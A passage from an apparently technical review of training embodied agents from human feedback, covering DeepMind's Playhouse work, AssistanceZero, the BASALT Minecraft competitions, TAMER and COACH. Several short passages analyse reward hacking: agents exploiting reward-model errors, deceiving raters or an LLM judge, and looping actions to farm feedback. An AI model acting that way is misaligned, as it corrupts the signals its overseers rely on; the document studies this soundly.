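D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{BC}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(a)}
$$

At each step, the agent decides whether to speak, and its choice of words has an effect only if it does. If the BC agent would speak at 1% of steps, the divergence for this decision is 0 when the new agent also speaks at 1% of steps, 0.14 when it speaks at 10%, and 1.6 when it speaks at 50%.

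Developers of language models generally apply this penalty to everything the model writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, uses it to keep a model from straying too far from its starting point and exploiting errors in the reward model. DeepMind's researchers found it necessary only for the decision about when to speak. Continued imitation probably constrained the rest of the policy in a similar way, because the behavioural cloning loss equals the KL divergence from people's behaviour to the agent's, plus a constant.

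The researchers didn't report what went wrong without the penalty. The agent may have learned to chatter, because relevant remarks earned positive marks, or it may have stopped talking to avoid wrong answers.

### Learned setters

A setter that responds to the solver and invents its own tasks would remove both limitations of setter replay. In 2022 the researchers trained such a setter, with the same architecture as the solver, by behavioural cloning on recordings of people giving instructions. They then froze its weights and let solvers practise with it.

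| Test | Solver trained with a learned setter, compared with setter replay |
|---|---|
| Live interaction with people | About equal |
| Recorded situations with ordinary instructions | About equal |
| Recorded situations where people had tried to challenge the agent | Worse |

The researchers suspected that only the hard situations made the difference, so they ran the test with ordinary instructions, and the result fits their guess. A likely explanation is that a setter trained to imitate people mostly produces typical requests. The solver would then seldom practise odd ones like "Bring me 2 water swimming objects", whereas setter replay can repeat them exactly.

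Learned setters can also ask for things that aren't in the room. When the Playroom's best agent played the setter and named an object with its colour, that object was present 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people. The measure is rough, since "Is there a red train?" is a reasonable question in a room without one, and people sometimes use colour names that the checking program doesn't know. Still, the gap suggests the solver would have spent some of its practice looking for objects that weren't there.

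Equal results in live tests are encouraging for a first attempt. A learned setter could generate new episodes indefinitely, but it is hard to make its requests coherent, possible and varied enough.

### Repeating the cycle

As the agent changes during training, it may start doing things that no rater has marked. If it learns to throw the duck onto the shelf from across the room, the reward model has to predict whether a rater would approve.

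Those guesses are unreliable, and they are likely to be too high for whatever the agent ends up doing, because training selects behaviour with a high predicted utility. If 100 ways of behaving are equally good, and the reward model's errors about them are random and normally distributed, the one with the highest predicted utility will be overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. More practice in the simulator can't correct this, because the same reward model scores all of it.

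The training cycle goes back to people and raters before the next round of reinforcement learning because new marks can correct the reward model. If the agent has learned to throw ducks and raters dislike it, the next reward model will learn to penalise throwing. DAgger is based on the same logic, as are the comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected throughout training.

DeepMind ran two rounds on tower-building requests, and each round produced a better agent. In both rounds, the reward model and the BC+RL agent started from the BC agent's weights instead of the previous round's. This presumably kept bad habits from carrying over into the second round, although the second agent also had to relearn useful behaviour. The old marks stayed in the training data, so the reward model could still detect mistakes that the improved agent no longer made.

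The researchers left open how often to collect new marks and how performance depends on the amount of feedback. Frequent rounds of collection keep the reward model close to the agent's behaviour, but each round takes up setters' and raters' time.

### Practising with simulated people

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant entirely with simulated people and proposed their approach as an alternative to RLHF. They used a building game based on Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. A person tries to build a particular house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The assistant can't see the plan, so it has to work out how to help by watching the person.

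This is an *assistance game*, in which both players receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The reward is the reduction in $d$, the number of blocks that somebody still has to place or break to finish the house:

$$
R_t = d(s_t) - d(s_{t+1})
$$

The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes. The agent gains 1 for a correct block and loses 1 for a wrong one. As with DeepMind's utility, the rewards add up to the difference between start and finish, so the agent gains nothing by placing and breaking the same block.

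An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, built none of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues believe the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on what the simulated person did and because even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. Most of the assistant's early blocks were mistakes, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best modified version built 7% of the house.

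The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one, and the network learns from the choices. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the number of actions the person took fell from 200 to 158.

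The simulated person has to resemble a real one, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared several versions. The simplest used reinforcement learning to build the house efficiently. Others learned by behavioural cloning from 18 recorded episodes of five people building houses. A method called piKL combined a cloned policy with search, so the simulated builder acted like a person while pursuing the goal.

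| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | House built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, another reinforcement learning method | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Reinforcement learning produced builders that were too fast and behaved unlike people. Builders trained by behavioural cloning predicted each action best but built only half as much as people did, probably because small errors accumulated. DeepMind's learned setters relied on behavioural cloning alone, but a setter mainly gives instructions, so its errors have less opportunity to accumulate than those of a builder working on a house.

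Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL for their final assistant and tested it with real people. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than when they worked alone. On average, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. They were especially impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had placed several blocks too high and the participant broke one or two, it broke the others.

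They argue that RLHF can reward an assistant for deceiving people, because a rater can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on the real goal. They also argue that RLHF for chatbots usually judges one reply at a time, which gives the assistant little reason to ask a question now in order to be more useful later. In an assistance game, the assistant is unsure of the goal and shares the reward for reaching it, so it has good reason to ask.

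The experiment doesn't test either claim, because it includes no assistant trained by RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues say they left one out because the standard method doesn't account for a second player, and because people would struggle to say whether moving left was better than moving up. They compared their assistant with an imitation-only one instead, noting that such training often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models. DeepMind's method could probably provide the missing comparison, since it already handles two players and its raters marked progress whenever they saw it instead of judging every movement. The imitation-only assistant also had few examples to learn from, because an expert played the assistant in only half of the 18 recorded episodes.

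The larger difference is the source of the reward. Every house in the game has a plan, so a program can count the wrong blocks during training. The Playhouse researchers needed human feedback because they had no such plan for "set a cup down near you". A responsive simulated person could replace the replayed setter there, but something would still have to judge the result. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having a second language model read a description of the task and decide whether the assistant succeeded. They expect this to reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated user would no longer earn a reward. The assistant could still learn to fool the judge, however.

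## Testing the agents and what feedback improved

The BC+RL agent earned more reward as it trained. That doesn't prove it became more useful to people, because the reward came from the model whose scores it was trained to increase. DeepMind had four other ways to measure an agent, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares them.

| Test | How it works | Rank correlation with interactive evaluation |
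|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | Software measures how well the agent predicts people's actions in held-back recordings | 0.46 |
| Scripted probe tasks | A program generates an instruction and detects success | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite (STS) | The agent continues alone from recorded situations, and people judge the recordings | 0.81 |
| Interactive evaluation | People instruct the agent live and judge whether it succeeded | – |

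### Testing with live setters

Interactive evaluation comes closest to measuring what the researchers wanted, an agent that people could work with, but it takes a lot of time. On average, they tested each agent in about 2,200 five-minute episodes with 3.5 instructions each, for a total of about 183 hours of play and 7,700 instructions.

The researchers could not control what people asked for, and scores varied between people and even between one person's sessions. People also tend to go easier on weaker agents, which probably made a weak agent look closer to a strong one than it was.

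A live agent also has to run fast enough to keep up with a person. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half the required speed, and the largest, with 165 million parameters, was too slow to test live.

### The two automatic tests

Prediction loss takes no extra work to obtain, since software calculates it during training anyway, but it gives every action the same weight. A player spends most of the time walking, turning or doing nothing, and may grab an object only once in a task.

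Suppose a task takes 300 actions, one of which is the grab. One agent gives the person's action a probability of 5% at the grab and 95% at each of the other 299 steps. Its total loss is $299 \times 0.051 + 3.0 = 18.3$. A second agent gives the person's action a probability of 90% at all 300 steps, for a total loss of $300 \times 0.105 = 31.6$. The first agent has the lower loss, but it will hardly ever pick up the duck when it should.

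Scripted probe tasks measure behaviour directly and show which skill is weak. But each one takes a lot of work to write, and together they cover only a small part of what people ask for. They are also easy to game. The researchers point out that someone could build an agent that does very well at one movement task but can't speak.

DeepMind trained one agent on the probe tasks' own scores, and it did poorly on the STS. Probe scores may be a fair guide to an agent's general ability as long as nobody trains on them.

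### The Standardised Test Suite, step by step

The STS is a compromise between live testing and the automatic tests. It keeps real human requests and human judges, but gives every agent the same requests.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The researchers picked ten for each of 16 categories, such as lifting, arranging objects and answering yes/no questions. They took them from a month of human-human episodes that they had kept out of training, and included easy and hard ones in every category.
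2. **Replay the lead-up.** The software restores the Playhouse and replays the recording from the solver's point of view. The agent sees what the original solver saw, and its memory receives the solver's actions as if they were its own.
3. **Hand over control.** At a fixed moment, for example just after the instruction, the agent begins to choose its own actions. It has a set amount of time. The setter does nothing from then on.
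4. **Repeat.** Each agent attempts every scenario ten times, which makes 1,600 recordings.
5. **Judge the recordings.** Raters skip through each video and place one marker, at the first success or the first failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the attempt counts as a failure.
6. **Calculate the score.** This is the percentage of attempts that succeeded, overall or by category.

Evaluating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing took, because raters didn't have to think up requests or wait while the agent crossed the house. With a quarter fewer people, the researchers could test 5.5 times as many agents a month. By the time they published, they had tested more than 500 agents and raised the agents' STS score by 24%.

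The raters' accuracy matters, since they are the only judges. The researchers mixed in reference episodes with known answers and measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two rates:

$$
\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes rated as successes}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures rated as failures}}{\text{all failures}}\right)
$$

A rater who always says "success" gets 50%, however good the agent is. DeepMind's raters got close to 90%.

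If both rates were 90%, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ would score $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. Agents with true success rates of 40% and 80% would score 42% and 74%. The raters' mistakes would shrink the gap between the agents by a fifth without changing their order, so they affect the ranking less than the scores.

Like setter replay, the STS can't test a conversation, because the setter stops acting at the handover. Both methods are impractical for most physical robots. Some STS questions are also easy to guess. An agent with no vision failed almost every instruction that required movement but did reasonably well on questions, presumably because it had learned which answers are common.

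### Does the STS agree with live tests?

The correlations in the table are Spearman rank correlations, which measure whether two tests put agents in the same order. Without ties, the formula is

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s ranks on the two tests. If two tests rank five agents the same way except that first and second place are swapped, and so are fourth and fifth, then $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. The STS and interactive evaluation agreed about that well.

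The published p-values imply that the comparison covered about 19 agents. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for the STS's correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, and the one for the scripted tasks from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The STS is probably the better guide, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. All the agents were variants of MIA, so the STS might be less accurate at ranking a very different kind of agent.

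For the feedback experiments, the researchers built a new version of the test with 162 harder scenarios, in which setters had tried to make an agent fail. One setter had asked, "Where is the ball in playroom which is not used for the tennis?" The 0.81 correlation with live results was measured on the original scenarios, and results on the harder ones may not follow live results as closely. For example, the solver trained with a learned setter did about as well as the standard solver in live tests but worse on the harder scenarios.

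### What feedback improved

In live tests, the BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the BC agent. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as both 92% and 93% of the human level, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. MIA had reached 75% of the human level a year earlier.

The agent failed nearly three times as often as people did (11% of the time, compared with about 4%), which is a bigger gap than "93% of the human level" suggests.

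The BC+RL agent also did better on all six scripted probe tasks. On the "Position" task (put one object next to another), its success rate was about double the BC agent's. The BC agent stopped improving on this task after about 700,000 updates, even with further training, which helps rule out longer training as the only reason the BC+RL agent did better.

The BC+RL agent improved at the probe tasks without being rewarded for them, by learning from human judgements of how agents handled people's requests. The agent trained on the probe scores did not become good at handling such requests. This is probably the best argument in the Playhouse results for using human judgements as the reward.

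On the hard STS scenarios, raters again judged the BC+RL agent significantly better than the BC agent. It was also quicker, both there and in live tests, especially at movement instructions. Discounting should have this effect, since the agent gets more reward by raising the utility early. However, the paper's evidence for the speedup is a curve of how many tasks each agent had completed by a given time, and an agent that succeeds more often will be ahead on that curve even if it isn't faster.

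### Feedback compared with a bigger network

The main BC+RL agent had 71 million parameters, and it beat a BC agent with 165 million on both the probe tasks and the STS. Training on feedback therefore improved performance more than doubling the size of the network did. The feedback took five million marks, but the agent was still small enough to run live.

The researchers also tested whether feedback would still help at other network sizes. They built networks with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters by changing the depth of the image network and the width of the transformer and memory. At each size, they trained a BC agent, then a reward model and a BC+RL agent.

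The BC+RL agent did better than the BC agent at all four sizes. Its performance improved as the networks grew and had not levelled off at 165 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. But the agent and its reward model grew together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A large agent with a small reward model might have done nearly as well, or might have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

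### Why answers improved less than actions

Feedback improved movement tasks considerably more than questions. The researchers don't explain why, but they suggest borrowing ideas from reinforcement learning for chatbots.

The low weight given to reinforcement learning for words may be partly responsible, but the tasks also differ. Putting a duck on a shelf takes a long series of actions, and a rater can mark several points along the way. The answer to "What is the color of rack?" is usually one word and gets one mark. If the agent gets the colour wrong because its image network can't distinguish pink from off-white, a negative mark provides little information about how to tell them apart.

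Answers also had less room to improve from correcting the slowness and clumsiness that the agents had learned by imitating people. These explanations are guesses, and DeepMind did not run the experiments that would distinguish between them.

### Two rounds of tower building

DeepMind repeated the full training cycle only in the tower-building experiment. For that experiment, it prompted setters to ask for a tower, usually with some extra condition, and they made their own requests about which objects to use and where to build.

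The researchers first recorded 55,000 episodes with the BC agent, had raters mark them, and used the marks to train a reward model and a BC+RL agent. They then recorded 66,000 episodes with the new agent, added the new marks to the old ones and trained again. They tested the results on an STS made of tower requests held back from training. The agent improved in both rounds, and after the second it scored higher than people did.

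The second round may have helped because people judged the improved agent's new behaviour, because the second reward model had more than twice as much data, or both. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another agent whose reward model learned from 66,000 extra episodes with the original BC agent, but they don't report one.

The amount of data is also a concern. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, the two rounds took over a year of play to improve performance on one kind of request. The paper also mentions a preliminary experiment with naming objects. The sentence describing it is unfinished, but seems to mean that the method worked less well there.

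### What "above human" means

The human baseline varies. People succeeded about 96% of the time in the live tests, but the average player scored about 73% on the original STS. The researchers say that experts can get close to 100% on the same scenarios, although they don't publish the data.

Their review of 100 failed human attempts shows why ordinary players did so badly.

| Reason for the failure | Attempts |
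|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was clumsy or careless | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player couldn't control the body | 2 |
| The rater was too strict | 15 |
| The player's answer was ambiguous | 15 |
| The rater marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |

If these proportions hold for all the failures, accepting the attempts in the last three rows would raise the human score from 73% to about 84%. Also leaving out the attempts where the player did nothing would raise it to about 90%.

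An agent doesn't skip tasks out of boredom as some players do, which helps it in comparisons with the average player. A BC+RL agent may also have an advantage with strict raters, because it can learn from thousands of marks that potted plants have to stand upright, while a player may never find this out.

DeepMind's imitation-only agents had already reached about the average human score on the original STS before the feedback experiments. So "above human" on the tower test means the agent beat ordinary players at one kind of task, under a time limit, not that it was better than someone who knew the controls and was trying. That is still a good result for an agent that started by copying ordinary players.

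### The BASALT competitions

All the Playhouse results come from one laboratory, which has not released the environment or the data. The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 were a more open test of similar ideas. Their organisers invited anyone to build agents for *Minecraft*, a game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks.

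There were four tasks, each with a short description in English and no reward function:

- **FindCave:** find a cave and end the episode inside it, within 3 minutes.
- **MakeWaterfall:** build a beautiful waterfall, then move to a good place to take a picture of it, within 5 minutes.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** build a pen beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village, within 5 minutes.
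- **BuildVillageHouse:** build a new house in the style of the village and show it off, within 12 minutes.

A program could detect water flowing down a mountain but could not judge whether the result was beautiful. Unlike Playhouse setters, the organisers announced all the tasks in advance.

Teams could use any method. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, allowed any feedback that people who knew Minecraft could give after less than half an hour of instruction. According to *Learning Mobile Manipulation* (2022), each team in the first year received 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task and could use up to four days of training and ten hours of additional human feedback for all four tasks together.

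To judge the agents, people watched videos of two of them attempting the same task in the same world, and chose the one that had done better. The two attempts shared a task and a starting point, so this avoided the problem that had put DeepMind off comparing Playhouse episodes. The organisers turned the choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system used in online gaming that resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. They then put the four tasks on a common scale:

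$$
\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}
$$

Here $x$ is an agent's rating on a task, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on it. If every agent is equally bad at building houses, $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it would turn meaningless differences into large ones. The minimum of 1 prevents this. Scores are only comparable within one competition, so a 0.7 in 2021 isn't equivalent to a 0.7 in 2022.

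### The first year: scripts and imitation

In their retrospective, Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that none of the top teams in 2021 used human feedback during training. The winners, KAIROS, labelled about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise things like caves and mountains. They combined it with a navigation policy learned by imitation and with hand-written rules for what to do next. The runners-up, Obsidian, relied entirely on imitation.

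The third-place team, NotYourRL, planned to use a reward model like that of Christiano and colleagues. They ran out of time to collect human comparisons, so they used software to generate them. The software always ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random movement, and later clips above earlier ones.

The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training the agent with it produced no visible improvement, so the team left it out of their entry. The model may have learned to recognise human play without learning much about the tasks themselves, such as making waterfalls or pens. As with the Playhouse's prediction loss, a good score on the training objective was little indication of how useful the agent would be.

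### The second year: feedback against the baseline

In 2022 teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had already learned to move around Minecraft from recordings of people playing. Feedback no longer had to improve an agent that could barely do anything, which made this closer to DeepMind's approach. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) reports the results.

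| Entry | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Image recognition and hand-written scripts, with VPT for moving around | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Finding the most similar moment in the demonstrations and copying what the person did | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Behavioural cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behavioural cloning from VPT | −0.32 |
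| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward model trained on human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus a reward model for preferences | −0.38 |
| Random actions | – | −1.35 |

KAIROS switched to a method much closer to RLHF, with a Bradley-Terry reward model, and fell from first place to slightly below the baseline. The competition's advisers gave both teams that used human feedback research prizes for their ideas. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), UniTeam did best among the entries that relied on learning, and its agent learned from demonstrations alone.

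The teams had very little human feedback, whereas DeepMind had five million marks, so this result is weaker evidence against human feedback than it may seem. The judges' 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, including extra questions and a written explanation. At that rate, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons, fewer than 30 per task. Shorter clips would be much quicker to judge, but a clip of a few seconds can't show whether somebody has built a good house.

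Weak agents also make comparisons less informative. Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw in 2021, compared with 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of the animal pen comparisons in 2022. The judges and the recruitment platform had also changed, so better agents may not be the only reason for the drop.

The scripts, by contrast, won because GoUp knew all four tasks beforehand and could write a routine for each, with separate steps for a house's pillars, walls and doors. Writing a program that does a task acceptably is often easier than writing one that can judge how well others do it. Such scripts would have been little use in the Playhouse, where nobody knew what a setter would ask next.

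### What the judges noticed

The judges also answered questions about particular qualities, such as which player seemed more human. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published all these answers as a dataset in *BEDD*. No learning algorithm beat the human experts on any quality.

GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but judges thought poorly of their locations and of the pictures it took. If the judges had recorded only whether a waterfall existed, GoUp would have seemed almost as good as people at the task. The random agent did well at avoiding harm, presumably because it hardly accomplished anything. A single success rate would hide differences like these, and so would the yes/no verdicts in the STS.

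### BASALT in 2026

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. Its agent, Mirror, uses one network to generate video of what a competent player would see next, and another to infer which keys and mouse movements would make that happen. Neither network needs rewards or human feedback. The first learns from videos of people playing, and the second learns from scratch by acting in the game and observing the results.

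| Task | Mirror | Behavioural cloning | KAIROS (2022) | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 27% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror was the best learned agent at finding caves and the first to make waterfalls without scripts or hand-built classifiers. A version that also learned from records of people's key presses and mouse movements reached 91% on finding caves and 45% on making waterfalls.

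*BEDD* specifies 11 test worlds for each task, and the agents' scores are all multiples of one eleventh, so Mirror probably found a cave in 9 of 11 worlds. The improvement to 91% would then be one extra cave. The scores are success rates rather than comparisons by judges, so the tie between Mirror and GoUp on waterfalls doesn't show which agent's waterfalls people would prefer.

No learned agent in the comparison completed a pen or house, even though people finish a pen in about two minutes. These agents would learn very little from yes/no verdicts on whether they finished, but a rater could still mark the first fence post in the right place, or the moment a cow starts to follow the player.

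## Learning from feedback given while the agent acts

The Playhouse raters judged recordings. In an older approach, a person watches the agent live and signals approval or disapproval, and the agent changes its behaviour straight away. This needs no separate round of rating, and a few minutes of feedback can be enough for a simple task. But the person has to react quickly, keep paying attention, and judge actions before seeing how they turn out.

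### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The trainer presses one key for "good" and another for "bad". The agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the trainer's signal for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

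$$
a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a')
$$

TAMER uses only the next signal the agent expects, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds up all the signals it expects in future. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who presses "good" has already thought about where the action leads, so the signal is a direct label on the action. The agent then only has to learn to predict labels, which is much easier than working out which of several hundred moves won a game.

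TAMER does not learn when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped responding. DeepMind's IBT model instead treats a lack of feedback as evidence that nothing changed.

The agent explores without ever trying actions at random. A trainer who dislikes an action keeps pressing "bad" until the action's predicted signal drops below that of some other action, which the agent then tries instead.

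### Matching a late signal to an action

People need at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast agent has taken another action. In Mountain Car, one of Knox and Stone's two test problems, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so a person's key press could be feedback on any of several recent actions.

TAMER divides the credit between them, using an assumed probability density $f$ for the human delay. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the signal and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

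$$
c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx
$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant that action. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the key press comes just as an action ends, the credits are:

| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 seconds before the signal | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 seconds | 0.25 |
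| 0.30 to 0.45 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 seconds | 0.375 |

Their model was linear, so its prediction is $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and $w$ holds the weights. When a signal $h$ arrives, TAMER averages the recent descriptions according to their credit and corrects the weights:

$$
\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar\phi)\,\bar\phi
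$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how much one signal can change the model's predictions. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the model will then predict a higher signal for similar actions.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where each action places one piece and delays in feedback hardly matter. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. One conventional learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games.

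Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents. On average, these agents did better than a conventional agent tuned to learn quickly, but they did better than one tuned for longer training only during the first five episodes. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen. In both problems, agents trained by people learned quickly at first, but conventionally trained agents could match or overtake them with enough practice.

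### Deep TAMER

TAMER's linear model needed a programmer to choose the features that described each state. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that worked from screen images of the Atari game *Bowling*. The player positions a character, rolls the ball, and can make it curve once on its way to the pins.

About a thousand human signals are too few to train a large image network, so the researchers trained the image part beforehand, without human feedback. It learned to compress two screen images into 100 numbers from which another network could reconstruct them. During live training, the researchers changed only the small network that predicted human signals from those numbers. That network had about 2,000 weights, judging by the published layer sizes, compared with 57 million in DeepMind's MIA.

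For each recent action, the network minimised

$$
\ell = w\,\big[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\big]^2
$$

where $w$ is now the credit from the delay distribution. The software also stored every signal with the actions it might refer to, and kept retraining on this store. The trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, while the network made an update from stored signals every 10.

Nine people took part. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes.

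| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | Passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15 |
| The original TAMER, with nine trainers | Learned nothing useful in 15 minutes |
| Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods | Learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and still failed after 50 to 100 million steps |

Six of the nine agents ended up bowling better than the person who trained them, and the other three bowled about as well, so people can evidently recognise a good throw even if they can't make one themselves.

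Deep TAMER treated all delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the trainer's feedback as equally likely. Agents did worse with a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested earlier. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw, and the older distribution assigns less than 1% of the credit to actions that far back.

*Bowling* suits this method unusually well because it has just four actions and the result of a throw is visible within seconds. Warnell and colleagues tested the method only on this game, because human training sessions were hard to obtain.

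### Trainers grade on a curve

TAMER treats the trainer's signal as a fixed function of the state and the action. Knox and Stone already suspected this was wrong, since people probably expect more from an agent as it gets better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this suspicion with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Online participants had to teach the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, which in the first two episodes was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third episode, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green squares but isn't the shortest, so all the participants judged the same first step.

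| Dog's behaviour until then | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked through the green squares | +9.8 |
| Alright: avoided them by a longer route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People praised a step from a dog that had behaved badly before and punished the same step from the other dogs, so their feedback depended on the agent's policy as well as on what it had just done.

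### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed to treat feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

$$
A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)
$$

Suppose an agent is holding a duck that belongs on a shelf. Putting it on the shelf is worth 10, putting it on a table is worth 6, and dropping it is worth 0. For an agent that always drops the duck, $V = 0$ and using the table has an advantage of 6. For an agent that always uses the shelf, $V = 10$ and using the table has an advantage of −4. Using the shelf then has an advantage of 0, so a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage can stop giving praise once the agent has learned.

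The dog experiment fits this only partly. The "alright" dog did what it had done before, so its step had an advantage of about zero, yet people punished it. They may have been comparing its behavior with the goal as well as with its past behavior, or lost patience because it wasn't improving.

The researchers' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), changes the policy's weights $\theta$ directly:

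$$
\Delta\theta_t = \alpha_t\, f_{t+1}\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} = \alpha_t\, f_{t+1}\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)
$$

Here $f_{t+1}$ is the trainer's signal after action $a_t$. COACH's rule has the same form as DeepMind's rule for updating the Playhouse agent, but it uses a person's reaction instead of a calculated surprise. A positive signal makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the signals equal the true advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. The trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

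For real-time use, COACH keeps a fading record of recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*:

$$
e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f_{t+1} e
$$

The delay $d$ skips the steps that the trainer hasn't had time to react to, and $\lambda$ sets how fast older actions fade. The researchers tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary signals they used $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves an action's share about every half second. For a special "+4" signal they used $\lambda = 0.9999$, which takes nearly four minutes to halve an action's share, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence of actions at once.

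COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked, so the test doesn't show how well anyone else would do.

### The same signals read as reward, value or advantage

In the earlier example, the agent holding the duck drops it at first, so the trainer gives +2 when the agent tries putting it on the table. Later the agent tries the shelf and gets +4. Once it chooses the shelf 80% of the time and the table 20%, the trainer has come to expect the shelf and gives only +1 for it. The trainer also gives +1 whenever the agent picks up the duck, and an episode ends when the duck is on the shelf.

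| The agent treats signals as... | Calculation | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to add up, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Table, pick up, table, pick up...: $(2 + 0.9 \times 1)/(1 - 0.9^2) = 15.3$. Shelf: 4 at most | To keep moving the duck on and off the table |
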